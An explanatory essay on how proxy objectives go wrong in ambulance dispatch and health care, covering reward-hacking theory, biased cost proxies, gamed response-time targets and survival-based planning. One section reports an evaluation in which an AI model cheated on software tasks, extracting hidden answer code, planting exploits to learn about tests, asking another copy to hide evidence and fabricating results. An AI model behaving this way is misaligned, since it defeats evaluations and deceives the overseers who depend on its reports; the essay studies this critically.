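| All attributes compete for one resource | Patients compete for ambulance minutes | Good when ambulances are scarce, poor on a quiet day |
| Freed resources can always raise the proxy further | The service runs out of lightly injured patients | Poor when there is spare capacity |
| Attributes change in tiny steps | A crew can't collect half a patient | Poor for one shift, better over a year |
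| An unmentioned attribute can fall very low | At worst, no severely injured patient gets help | The harm is grave but has a limit |
| The robot pursues the proxy to the end | Staff can often overrule the software | Depends on how often they do |
| One human has fixed preferences | Patients, crews and taxpayers disagree | Poor |

The theorem also differs from the shift example in what the proxy omits. It covers attributes that earn nothing. The red patients in the disaster model of Aringhieri and colleagues fit this case because they earn no points and depend entirely on a constraint. In the shift example, a severely injured patient does earn a point, so the formula includes these patients but gives them too little weight, which the theorem doesn't cover. The result is as extreme as the theorem's only because each trade of one severely injured patient for three lightly injured ones raises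 the score by the same amount.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that three remedies work, provided that further gains in an attribute never become more valuable or easier to achieve. One is to make the robot hold every unmentioned attribute at its starting level. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, as long as the proxy values the mentioned attributes correctly. A dispatch service could try this by allowing faster service for the lightly injured only if the severely injured wait no longer than they do now. But somebody has to know which attributes to protect, and the original problem came from forgetting one. The rule would also preserve any existing neglect.

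Another remedy is for the human to revise the proxy regularly. This guarantees nothing on its own, because a robot might destroy a great deal of something the proxy omits for a tiny gain in the proxy, so the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. Regular revision does provide a guarantee if the robot wastes nothing, lowering unmentioned attributes only as far as this raises the proxy. The human then includes in the proxy the attributes for which an extra unit of resource does the most good, and updates the list before their ranking changes. This requires the robot to change the world more slowly than people can react. A monthly review might catch a gradual decline in care for the severely injured, but it would come too late after a train crash, when the decisions are over within hours.

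Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. At each step, the human lets the robot trade only between the attributes where the resource does the most and the least good, with everything else fixed. Repeating this leads to the best possible state. For an ambulance service, this would mean repeatedly moving minutes from the patients who gain least from them to those who gain most. All of these proofs assume a human who can judge how much each attribute matters at the current state, and a service that has never measured how its severely injured patients fare would find that hard.

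### When a proxy is safe to maximise

A proxy can be incomplete and still harmless. Skalse and colleagues asked when this is so, and based their answer on pairs of policies. A proxy and a true objective are hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

$J$ is the expected total reward of a policy. A proxy is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise $J$ under the proxy reward while lowering it under the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

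Their main example is a robot that can clean any or all of three rooms. Suppose cleaning the attic is really worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, while the proxy gives one point for each room. This proxy is unhackable, because any two rooms are worth more than any single one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy becomes hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (2 points) above the kitchen alone (1 point), although they are worth only 2.5. Counting patients has the same weakness. It does no harm among people with similar injuries, but it can go wrong when helping one patient matters more than helping two others.

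The main result is much more pessimistic. If policies may involve chance, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two scores all policies equally. Suppose the two objectives have the same best plan, which scores 1 on both, and the same worst plan, which scores 0 on both. A third plan scores 0.8 on the true objective and 0.4 on the proxy. A policy that picks the best plan with a probability of 60% and the worst plan otherwise scores 0.6 on both, so the proxy ranks it above the third plan and the true objective ranks it below. Whenever the third plan's two scores differ, some mix of the best and worst plans scores between them and is ranked inconsistently in the same way. Skalse and colleagues prove that the result holds even among only those policies that score nearly as high as possible on the proxy.

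No ambulance service wants to choose patients at random, and a planner usually chooses from a finite list of definite plans. A useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite list if at least two of its plans really differ. But the number of patients served isn't necessarily such a proxy. In the shift example, it ranks the four plans in exactly the wrong order if helping one severely injured patient is worth more than helping three lightly injured ones.

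A hackable proxy may also never be hacked in practice. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" because it counts bad switches that a search might never find. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built proxies by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. In some such experiments, the true reward rises with the proxy at first, then collapses as optimisation continues.

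*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical definition of reward hacking, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes as less strict. It starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and counts a measure as a proxy if it correlates with the true objective under that policy, as average speed does with shorter commutes. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to worse results on the true objective than the base policy does. For dispatch, the obvious base policy is to send the closest ambulance. A service could use its own records to check whether the severely injured fare worse, on a measure chosen in advance, after software replaces that policy.

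### Rewarding the ambulance for arriving

A fast ambulance arrival is a means to the patient's recovery. Designers may be tempted to reward it anyway, because arrivals are easy to record and happen many times a day. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that even a small reward for a means can ruin the result.

In their example, an agent moves between three states. It starts in a common state, which gives no reward and is hard to leave. From there it can reach an intermediate state, where it loses 1 point per step, and then the goal, where it receives a large reward $M$. After the goal, the agent returns to the common state. It can also stay in the intermediate state indefinitely.

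Suppose reaching the goal earns 100 points and each attempt to leave the common state has a 1% chance of success. A full round then takes 102 steps on average and earns $100 - 1 = 99$ points, or about 0.97 per step. To encourage progress, the designer gives the intermediate state a reward of 5 points, a twentieth of the goal's. Going round now earns $105/102 \approx 1.03$ points per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5, so the agent stays there permanently. By the true reward, it loses a point at every step, which is the worst possible average. Even a reward of 1 point would have had the same effect.

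The example is so sensitive because the agent can't return to the goal often but can return to the intermediate state as often as it likes. Ambulance work is somewhat similar, because taking a severely injured patient to hospital occupies the crew for an hour, while short jobs allow one arrival after another. Suppose a severely injured patient's recovery earns 10 points, any arrival earns $a$, and the benefit to the lightly injured earns nothing. An hour with one severely injured patient earns $a + 10$, and an hour with three lightly injured ones earns $3a$. The software favours the lightly injured once $a$ exceeds 5, so with these numbers a slight reward for arriving does no damage. But if queues at the hospital stretch the severe job to five hours, the crew could make 15 other arrivals in that time, and $a$ only has to exceed about 0.7. Those arrivals do some good, though, unlike the steps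 in the intermediate state.

Marklund and colleagues prove their theorem only for the three-state example, but they describe similar behaviour elsewhere. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent with a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed on the top rung because the learned reward was high there. They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Real therapists first ask patients to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute, then build up to longer periods. A system that earns reward for each short success, and loses the patient once he is cured, would earn the most by never moving on to longer periods. The mistake can occur even when nobody writes the reward by hand, because people choose with the future in mind. A system that learns from their choices may infer that they like vegetables when they eat them to stay healthy.

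### A proxy for medical need

The best-known medical case of a misleading proxy involves commercial software that American health systems used to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, gained access to the inputs, predictions and outcomes of one widely used product. The product estimated need by predicting how much each patient would cost in the coming year.

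The choice looked reasonable because sick people usually cost more. But Black patients had less access to care, so they cost less than white patients at the same level of health. The difference was $1,801 a year for patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, according to *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions* (Autor, 2025), course slides that reproduce part of the paper. Black patients therefore had to be considerably sicker than white patients to get the same score. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified for the programme automatically, and 17.7% of them were Black. In a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, that share rose to 46.5%.

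The software didn't use race as an input, and it predicted costs well. At the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and care for white patients $4,995. An accuracy evaluation would have found almost nothing wrong, because the error was choosing to predict costs. A more accurate model of costs would have kept the bias. In the terms used for dispatch, the service had chosen the wrong measure, and changing the aggregation rule would not have corrected the error.

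The researchers corrected the software by changing what it predicted. According to PBS, they trained a new version on data about patients' health and reduced the bias by 84%. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Obermeyer and colleagues cautioned that they had studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre, so the figures may not hold elsewhere. The same kind of error could easily occur in ambulance planning, because software that estimates need from past calls will underestimate it wherever people hesitate to phone for an ambulance.

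### Whether more capable models fill the gaps themselves

One might reply that all this applies only to primitive software. A modern language model is trained on a great deal of text about ambulances and triage. If it were told to serve as many patients as possible, its response would probably include a question about the severely injured before anyone else had raised the issue. If so, the knowledge of implied terms that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield found missing in robots is now widely available, and the problem should shrink as models improve.

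The reply is probably right about knowledge, but a model that knows what people want may still not act on it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model (*GPT-5.6 Preview System Card*, 2026). It gave the model software tasks and checked for cheating, which it defines as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. In another it submitted intermediate work with hidden exploits that revealed information about the tests it had to pass.

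GPT-5.6 cheated often enough to spoil METR's measurement of its "50% time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
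|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measure of the model's ability. The gap between the first and last rows is still informative for alignment, because it shows how far a score can differ from the skill it is supposed to measure when the system being tested looks for ways around the test.

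Ignorance doesn't seem to explain the behaviour. METR lists concealing misbehaviour among the model's undesirable tendencies, and the incidents OpenAI shared included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. A system that had merely misunderstood its instructions would have had little reason to hide anything. According to R&D World, OpenAI also acknowledges in its safety documentation instances of cheating on tasks and fabricating research results.

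The evidence concerns only one model, and METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often cheating occurs, so clearer instructions might reduce it. OpenAI also had the right to review the post before publication, although METR states that it didn't change its conclusions because of this. The most important limit is that the agents were solving software tasks, which differs greatly from dispatching ambulances. The tests refute the claim that more capable agents reliably respect the intent of a task, but an ambulance service can't use them to estimate how often dispatch software would exploit a loophole.

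The reply doesn't apply to most of the dispatch software described so far. A solver that searches for the plan with the highest count doesn't interpret instructions or understand what a patient is, and a more capable solver just finds the highest count faster. A language model could help earlier by reviewing a draft objective and pointing out that it ignores severity. The service would still have to decide how many lightly injured patients one severely injured patient should outweigh, because no model can infer the intended answer if the people in charge have never agreed on one.

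## What response-time targets did in practice

People can also raise a number at the expense of its purpose. For about two decades, ambulance services in England had a national target of reaching 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. The target was an objective in the same sense as the patient count in the shift example, though people pursued it without AI. Inspectors and researchers documented what managers and control rooms did to meet it.

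### A score with a cliff at eight minutes

A response-time target requires a service to reach a given share of calls within a set number of minutes. If crews respond to call $i$ after $t_i$ minutes, and there are $n$ calls, the English target was

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[t_i \le 8] \;\ge\; 0.75.$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[t_i \le 8]$ equals 1 if the crew arrives within eight minutes and 0 otherwise. Arriving at 8:01 instead of 7:59 therefore lowers the score from 1 to 0. Arrivals at three and seven minutes count the same, as do arrivals at nine and ninety minutes.

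The lack of any reward after the limit is more dangerous. Suppose one ambulance is free, a man has already waited nine minutes, and a woman has just called from six minutes away. The service can no longer meet the target for the man, so a dispatcher who maximises the number of calls reached on time sends the crew to the woman. If a third person calls before the crew has finished, the same reasoning puts that caller ahead of the man too. A time limit therefore has the opposite effect to ageing, because a patient's priority drops to zero once the limit has passed.

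The limit also affects which ambulance to send. Suppose two calls come in quick succession, and the first ambulance to leave won't be back in time for the second call. These are the driving times in minutes:

| | Ambulance A | Ambulance B |
|---|---|---|
| First call | 1 | 7 |
| Second call | 7 | 9 |

If the closest ambulance goes to the first call, the two patients wait 1 and 9 minutes, so one is late and the mean wait is 5 minutes. If B goes to the first call instead, both patients wait 7 minutes. Neither is late, but the mean rises to 7 minutes because the first patient waits six minutes longer so that the second can wait two minutes less. This improves the score even if the first patient is in cardiac arrest, which would make it a terrible choice.

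Sending an ambulance from further away can sometimes reduce both late arrivals and the mean response time. Suppose ambulance A is 3 minutes from the first call and 5 from the second, while B is 7 minutes from the first and 12 from the second. Sending B to the first call and keeping A for the second removes the late arrival and cuts the mean from 7.5 minutes to 6. The share of late arrivals alone can't distinguish this case from the previous one, so a study of a dispatch rule should report both figures, preferably by severity.

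### Why coverage models favour towns

Planners can use the same limit to decide where ambulances should wait. Maximum-coverage location models, which go back to Church and ReVelle in 1974, choose sites so that as many calls as possible fall within reach. In a basic version, area $i$ has $a_i$ calls a year, $x_j$ is 1 if the service puts an ambulance at site $j$, and $y_i$ is 1 if some ambulance can reach area $i$ in time:

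$$\max \sum_i a_i y_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i \le \sum_{j \in N_i} x_j, \qquad \sum_j x_j = p.$$

$N_i$ is the set of sites within eight minutes of area $i$, and $p$ is the number of ambulances. Under the first constraint, an area counts as covered only if at least one of those sites has an ambulance.

Suppose a service has one ambulance, which can cover either a town that makes 800 calls a year or one of two villages that make 100 each. The model places the ambulance in the town, which covers 80% of all calls. On paper, the service meets a 75% target without covering either village, and its score is the same whether villagers wait 20 minutes or an hour.

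In the basic model, one ambulance fully covers the town, so a second would go to a village. But an ambulance out on a job can't respond to another call. Suppose each town ambulance is busy 30% of the time, independently of the other. One ambulance then covers 560 of the town's calls. A second one in the town would be free for 70% of the 240 calls the first misses, which adds 168. In a village, it could add at most 100. A more realistic model can therefore favour the town more strongly than the basic one.

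Villagers lose out because few of them live in any one place. The calculation would be the same even if every village call were for a limb crushed in a farm accident and every town call for a sprained ankle. Weighting calls by severity would change the calculation, but it wouldn't ensure horizontal equity between town and village.

### The English target from 1996 to 2005

The first national standards for ambulance services in the UK, set in 1974, treated all emergency calls alike. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) describes how England later divided calls into three categories. Category A was for emergencies that might be immediately life-threatening, B for serious ones that weren't, and C for the rest. The eight-minute target applied only to category A, so the government prioritised severe cases by choosing which calls to count.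 Ambulance trusts, the NHS organisations that run the service in each region, were supposed to meet the target by March 2001.

The government's medical argument was that the target could save as many as 1,800 heart attack patients under 75 each year. Bevan and Hamblin discuss a Scottish study of cardiac arrest patients whom crews had reached within 14 minutes. Only 6% survived to leave hospital, and the researchers estimated that 8% would have done so if crews had arrived within eight minutes, and 10% within five. These findings support faster responses but don't justify a sharp cutoff at eight minutes, since the researchers also stressed that a quicker response is better and recommended equipping firefighters, police or volunteers to get there sooner.

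Until 2002, missing the target had few consequences. Then the government began rating every ambulance trust each year from zero to three stars. A trust that reached fewer than 65% of its category A calls within eight minutes could get no stars, and its chief executive might lose their job. The table gives the number of trusts that met each standard, out of 32 in the first year and 31 afterwards.

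| Standard | Role in the ratings | 2000–01 | 2001–02 | 2002–03 | 2003–04 | 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of category A within 8 min | Key target | 3 | 13 | 17 | 22 | 26 |
| 95% of category A within 14 min (urban) or 19 (rural) | Key target | 19 | 24 | 22 | 21 | 25 |
| 95% of B and C within 14 or 19 min | Minor target, dropped in 2004 | 13 | 18 | 13 | 11 | 7* |
| 75% of B and C within 8 min | None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

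*April to September 2004 only.

Services improved most where the penalty was largest. They got slightly worse on the minor target, and worse again after the government dropped it. Wales had the same eight-minute target without star ratings and never met it. Its government responded by lowering the required share to 65% in 2004 and 60% in 2005, and the service missed those levels too. Scotland and Northern Ireland also stayed below 60%. The Welsh service spent more per head than rural services in England, so lower spending doesn't explain its result.

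Much of the English improvement seems to have been real. London raised its share from 40% to 75.1% with a service improvement plan, and Essex changed its staffing and bought new vehicles and equipment. The target probably got ambulances to Londoners with life-threatening emergencies faster.

### Altered times and altered categories

Some of the improvement came from changing the records. The Commission for Health Improvement, which then inspected the health service, found that one ambulance service had "corrected" response times of more than eight minutes to less than eight. A reanalysis of data from all English ambulance trusts found such corrections in about a third of them.

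Inspectors detected altered records from the pattern of the times. In unaltered records, the number of responses falls unevenly from one minute to the next with no jump at the target, whereas in altered records responses pile up just before the target and are missing just after it. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reproduces an example with a tall spike at exactly eight minutes. Where the pattern looked suspicious, inspectors fitted a trend to the calls between 7:01 and 8:00 and used it to predict the number between 8:01 and 9:00. In most of the cases they judged significant, the recorded number fell outside the range that the trend made plausible. One trust had a spike at every minute, which turned out to be the result of poor record-keeping, as staff had entered many of the times to the nearest minute.

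The inspectors estimated that corrections had raised a trust's result by at most 6%, while results had improved by up to 20% since 1999. Bevan and Hamblin therefore conclude that the ratings produced substantial improvements. Bevan and Hood had been less confident three years earlier. They pointed out that nobody had systematically audited the data, much of which came from the organisations being assessed, and that worse performance outside the targets might have offset the gains.

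Altering a call's category, unlike altering its recorded response time, can change who waits. The proportion of calls in category A ranged from under 10% to over 50% between trusts, far more than real differences between patients could explain. Staff at many trusts alleged that control rooms put a call into category A if they expected to reach it within eight minutes and into B or C if they didn't. Deliberate under-triage of this kind would raise a trust's score against the target, but it would also rate a severely injured man as less urgent because he was far away, and give the dispatcher a reason to send the ambulance elsewhere.

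There is much less evidence for this than for altered response times. Inspectors found hard evidence of it only once, and that trust stopped. But in 2006, after whistle-blowers came forward, an audit found that six of 31 trusts had failed to record response times accurately. Some had changed the urgency of a call after the job to fit the time the crew had taken. Control-room staff at the Wiltshire service altered the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006, although inspectors had identified the service as one of the worst offenders up to three years earlier.

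The target also had effects that involved no falsified records. A patient whose family doctor requested an ambulance urgently didn't count as category A, so the service could put that patient behind a less serious case that did. Staff commonly felt that saving a patient after 8.01 minutes counted as a failure. Some trusts allegedly moved ambulances from the countryside to towns, as the coverage model would recommend. Bevan and Hamblin call this a logical response to the target, but doubt that those who wrote it would have accepted the result. The second key target, 95% within 14 or 19 minutes, limited how many rural patients a trust could neglect, but didn't protect the slowest 5%.

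According to Bevan and Hood, trusts tried to meet the 75% target but not to exceed it. They compare this with Soviet factories, where a wise director fulfilled 105% of the plan but never 125%, because the planners would then raise next year's target. A trust well above 75% could let its service get worse without penalty.

Targets for different organisations could also conflict. English hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours, and some kept new arrivals outside in ambulances until they were confident of meeting that limit. Other patients needed those ambulances, and Bevan and Hood think the practice may have delayed help for seriously ill people.

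As a remedy, Bevan and Hamblin proposed measuring more than speed, including whether ambulances carry defibrillators and how often crews restart a patient's heart after a cardiac arrest. If recorded response times improve but crews don't restart more hearts, an auditor has reason to ask how the times improved. Measuring outcomes could thus expose manipulation of a proxy such as response time, even if the service kept using it for everyday management.

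### Stopping the clock, and the reform of 2017

By 2017, the categories for the most urgent calls had new names, but the target was nearly the same. The National Audit Office's *NHS Ambulance Services* (2017) describes two groups, Red 1 for the most time-critical emergencies and Red 2 for serious but less time-critical ones, including strokes and heart attacks. Services had to respond to 75% of the calls in each group within eight minutes. If a patient needed transport, a vehicle that could carry them was supposed to arrive within 19 minutes in 95% of cases.

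The clock for the eight-minute target stopped when the first official responder arrived, even if that was a paramedic on a motorbike. This makes sense for a cardiac arrest, where a defibrillator matters more than a stretcher. But a woman with a crushed pelvis needs an ambulance to take her to hospital. If the motorbike reached her in seven minutes, her call would meet the target even if the ambulance took much longer.

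The response-time target was meant to get help to the most seriously ill, but it used up vehicles they needed. According to Turner (2017), in *The Ambulance Response Programme*, services under these rules dispatched vehicles before they knew what was wrong, sent several to one patient, sent fast cars to "stop the clock", and repeatedly called vehicles back. Patients waited a long time for a vehicle that could transport them, and those with less urgent calls also faced long waits. An earlier review, the National Audit Office's *Transforming NHS ambulance services*, linked the focus on speed to sending several vehicles to the same call, which added up to millions of unnecessary ambulance journeys.

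The Ambulance Response Programme tried to change this in stages. Turner, Jacques and colleagues evaluated it for NHS England, which oversees the health service, in *Ambulance Response Programme* (2017). In the first stage, which began in October 2015, call-takers first asked a few questions to identify the most urgent cases, and a vehicle left for those at once. For all other calls, they could take more time to find out what the patient needed before sending anything. The evaluation suggested limiting this time to 240 seconds.

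When ambulance services waited up to four minutes before dispatch, 23 of 30 indicators improved compared with services that hadn't made the change, and the few that got worse concerned lower-priority calls. The share of Red 2 calls reached within eight minutes rose by 6.6%. Crews arrived sooner because control rooms sent fewer vehicles to people who didn't need them. Turner and colleagues estimated that, nationally, the change could free enough vehicles for 10,243 additional responses a week.

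The risk was that staff would miss an urgent case during the first questions. In most services, they identified about 75% of Red 1 and cardiac arrest calls and sent a vehicle before full triage began, so about a quarter depended on the later questions. The weekly safety reports listed no serious incidents linked to the change, which is reassuring, but such reports only include harm that somebody recognises and reports.

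The second stage replaced the call categories in three services from April 2016. The old rules required an eight-minute response for at least half of all callers, which Turner and colleagues call simply unachievable. A first attempt produced one category that was too large to help dispatchers set priorities. Under the revised version, 6% to 11% of calls fell into the top category, depending on the service, and 42% to 56% into the second. Narrowing the top category is also a way of giving priority to the few callers who are about to die, because a target that covers half of all callers does little for them.

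The evidence for the second stage is much weaker. It had run for only a short time and had no comparison group, so the evaluators wrote that they couldn't call the new model "better" or "worse", only different. Response times held steady in the three services while they continued to deteriorate elsewhere. In two of the three, the slowest rural responses got faster, but urban areas were under clear pressure. The call-taking systems also couldn't distinguish well between patients who needed transport and those who didn't, and an algorithm that used the same answers would have the same problem.

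Hunt (2017), then Secretary of State for Health, published the evaluation and the resulting recommendations in July 2017, and authorised NHS England to introduce the changes in every ambulance service in the country. The University of Sheffield, where the evaluators worked, later claimed that every regional service now met the standard for the most serious calls, compared with one in ten before. That claim is out of date, and it overstates the reform's success because the standard had changed as well as the performance.

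### The new standards and the times in 2026

The current system has four categories. Category 1 is for life-threatening illnesses and injuries, category 2 for other emergencies, and categories 3 and 4 for less urgent problems. In January 2026, about 10% of incidents were in category 1 and 51% in category 2, based on figures from NHS Providers, which represents NHS trusts.

For category 1, the average response must take no more than 7 minutes, and 90% of responses must take no more than 15. These two measures replace the old cutoff, and each partly makes up for what the other misses. Every minute counts toward the average, so crews still have a reason to hurry when they can't reach a patient within seven minutes. The 90th percentile limits slow responses but doesn't measure how late the slowest tenth are. If nine patients in a hundred are already past 15 minutes, each could wait another hour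 without changing the 90th percentile, but the average would rise by 5.4 minutes.

A target based on the average wait can still favour towns. In the example of the town and the villages, saving one minute for each of the town's 800 callers cuts the total wait by 800 minutes, while saving seven minutes for each of a village's 100 callers cuts it by only 700.

NHS England's *Statistical Note* (2026) gives these response times for July 2026, in hours, minutes and seconds:

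| Category | Average | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:08:00 | 0:14:23 |
| 2 | 0:29:49 | 1:00:39 |
| 3 | 1:51:27 | 4:19:33 |
| 4 | 2:24:42 | 5:36:41 |

The most urgent patients wait the shortest time, as they should. But the service has missed the seven-minute average target for category 1 in every month since April 2021, while it has met the 15-minute limit in every month since December 2024. The service therefore appears to be failing or succeeding depending on which target a journalist reports.

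Category 2 is more worrying because it contains about half of all incidents, and one in ten of its patients waited over an hour in July. Its standard is an average of 18 minutes. According to NHS Providers, NHS England temporarily changed this to 30 minutes as part of a recovery plan, but the January average was still longer, at 35:04. In April, NHS England reported the fastest averages for categories 2 and 3 in five years. The 30-minute target may be more realistic, but relaxing a target doesn't help a stroke patient recover.

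For category 1 patients, the new statistics also include the time until the vehicle that takes them to hospital arrives, which the old response-time measure left out. That time averaged 9 minutes 41 seconds in July. A service can therefore no longer hide a long wait for transport by sending a motorbike. Handing over a patient at the hospital took an average of 28 minutes.

NHS England calculates the national percentiles by averaging the trusts' percentiles, weighted by their number of incidents, rather than from all the individual calls. A small rural trust with very long waits therefore moves the national figure only slightly.

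These figures cannot show how services would have performed without the reform. Demand has also changed. NHS England's *NHS elective performance at 5-year high amid record demand* (2026) reports that October 2026 was the busiest month on record for ambulance crews, with almost 870,000 incidents.

Long waits can become much more common while the typical wait changes little, as happened in the United States. HealthDay's *When Every Minute Counts, More 911 Callers Are Waiting For Help* (2026) reports a Washington Post analysis of 173 million calls. Between 2018 and 2025, the median wait for critical calls rose from seven minutes to eight, while the share of patients who waited at least half an hour rose by 46%, from about 1 in 57 to 1 in 39. In rural areas, the share was about 1 in 10. The article points to closed stations, rising demand, and insurance rules as causes, not to response-time targets.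 Insurers mostly pay for an ambulance only if it takes the patient to hospital, however much care the crew gives on the scene.

### Seattle's nurse line

Seattle's headline figure was the number of callers diverted to a nurse line instead of getting the usual ambulance response. The fire department has had the line since 2022, and since December 2023 AI prompts have steered some 911 callers towards it. Callers on the nurse line could still get an ambulance, but those rides were exempt from the response-time standards for other ambulances.

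The line has a sensible purpose, since someone with a minor problem may need advice more than a crew, and every ambulance that stays free can go to someone in danger. In the shift example, sending a few of the twelve lightly injured patients to a nurse would free enough time to serve another severely injured one. Diversion could therefore help the severely injured, whom a patient count leaves out.

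The effect of diversion depends on which callers are diverted and what happens to them next. The reported rise in diversions was first 50% and later 32%, but neither figure measures whether those callers got suitable care in time. A diversion counts as a success as soon as the caller leaves the emergency queue, even if the call-taker has underestimated how ill they are. If the caller then needs an ambulance after all, a ride that is exempt from the targets can take hours without worsening the official response times.

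One reported wait lasted ten hours. Its length alone doesn't show whether the AI prompts, the nurse line or a shortage of ambulances caused it. The case also differs from those in which software maximises a score, because people ran the service. They used diversions to report its success, while some of the waits went unmeasured. To judge the nurse line, the city would need to know how long diverted patients waited, how many later turned out to be seriously ill, and whether errors fell more heavily on some groups than on others. Questions from the city council and questions about equity continued into November 2026. The city's August 2026 impact assessment doesn't address them, because it covers a separate pilot in which AI transcribes calls.

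## Counting survival and health gain instead of patients reached

Patient counts, diversion counts and response-time targets record what a service did, but not whether a patient lived. The most direct fix is to score each response by how much it improves the patient's chances. The total can still be a plain sum of the scores. A woman with a crushed pelvis may then add far more to the total than a man with a sprained wrist, without any special rule in her favour.

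### A survival curve for cardiac arrest

A survival function gives the probability that a patient survives if help arrives after $t$ minutes. Erkut, Ingolfsson and Erdoğan (2007), in *Ambulance Location for Maximum Survival*, compare four such functions for cardiac arrest outside hospital. The simplest one comes from De Maio and colleagues, who used data from Ontario:

$$s(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,0.679 + 0.262\,t}}.$$

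Survival here means leaving hospital alive.

| Response time | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| 0 min | 34% |
| 4 min | 15% |
| 8 min | 6% |
| 12 min | 2% |

The first four minutes of delay reduce the chance of survival by about 19 percentage points, the next four minutes by 9, and the four after that by only 4. An eight-minute target treats delay in nearly the opposite way, with no penalty for the first eight minutes and a large one for the next second.

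In the earlier example of two calls, sending the closest ambulance first led to waits of 1 and 9 minutes, while holding it back led to two waits of 7 minutes. The eight-minute target favours holding it back. If both patients are in cardiac arrest, the curve puts their chances of survival at 28% and 5% when the closest ambulance goes first, but only about 7.5% each when it is held back. Holding it back lowers the expected number of survivors from 0.33 to 0.15, so software that maximised survival would send the closest ambulance first.

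A survival measure doesn't remove every problem with the target. Suppose a man and a woman are both in cardiac arrest, each six minutes from the only free ambulance. He has waited nine minutes, and she has just called. The crew could reach her 6 minutes after her call, when her chance of survival is 9.5%, or him 15 minutes after his, when his chance is 1%. Maximising survival sends the ambulance to her, as the target did. There is now a medical reason for the choice, but the man's chance is so low partly because the service has kept him waiting. Park and Lee (2019), in *Two-Tiered Ambulance Dispatch and Redeployment considering Patient Severity Classification Errors*, raise this as an ethical objection to survival functions, which can put a patient with a high but rapidly falling chance ahead of one whose chance is already low.

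Errors at long response times can do particular harm, because sending help to a patient whose estimated chance of survival is zero adds nothing to the total the software maximizes. One of the four functions, by Larsen and colleagues, is a straight line fitted to data from King County, Washington. Erkut and colleagues compare the functions under assumptions that include advanced care starting only at the hospital, 16 minutes after the crew arrives. Under those assumptions, the survival predicted by the line falls to zero at a response time of just under six minutes. But between 3% and 20% of patients survived where the formula predicted that nobody would.

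### Placing ambulances by expected survivors

Erkut and colleagues put a survival function into the kind of location model that planners use for coverage. The new objective is

$$\max \sum_i d_i \sum_j s(t_{ji} + t_d)\, y_{ij}.$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of urgent calls from area $i$, $t_{ji}$ is the driving time from station $j$, and $t_d$ is the delay before the ambulance leaves. The variable $y_{ij}$ is 1 if station $j$ serves area $i$ and 0 otherwise. A coverage model would use 1 or 0 for each area instead of the survival probability.

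They tested this on data from Edmonton, Canada, with 180 areas and 16 possible station sites, and varied the number of stations from 1 to 16. The plans that maximised coverage had up to 7.7% fewer expected survivors than the plans that maximised survival. The plans that minimised the average distance to the nearest station had up to 23.5% fewer. Minimising average distance can shorten a few very long responses, which hardly affects survival, while lengthening short ones, which affects survival a lot.

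Coverage was also a poor basis for deciding how many stations to build. Going from eight stations to nine reduced the expected number of survivors, because the plan with the best coverage moved stations to bring more areas just inside the time limit. Thirteen stations covered the whole city, so a fourteenth could not increase coverage, although it would still have saved lives.

The advantage shrinks when the coverage model is more realistic. The table shows expected survivors for one case, in which six ambulances are each busy 30% of the time.

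| Objective | Simple model | Model with busy ambulances and uncertain response times |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest average response time | 697 | 745 |
| Highest coverage | 762 | 809 |
| Highest survival | 809 | 809 |

When response times are uncertain, each area has a probability of an ambulance arriving in time, rather than being simply covered or uncovered. That probability falls gradually with distance, as survival does. Across 126 combinations of fleet size and workload, the most realistic coverage and survival models gave the same result in 40% of cases, the survival model did better in 34%, and the coverage model did better in the rest. The coverage model could do better because the calculation didn't guarantee finding the best plan. A service that already uses a sophisticated coverage model may therefore gain little from switching to a survival model, while one that uses a simple cutoff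 could gain several per cent.

The survivor numbers aren't realistic, because the model applied a cardiac arrest curve to every urgent call. In Calgary, where Erkut and colleagues had detailed records, heart problems and chest pain made up only 17.4% of the highest-priority calls in 2004. The comparison between plans is more trustworthy, because replacing the curve with a higher or lower one left the best sites unchanged for every number of stations. But all three curves fall from the first minute, so this test doesn't cover injuries for which the time to surgery matters more than the time until a crew arrives.

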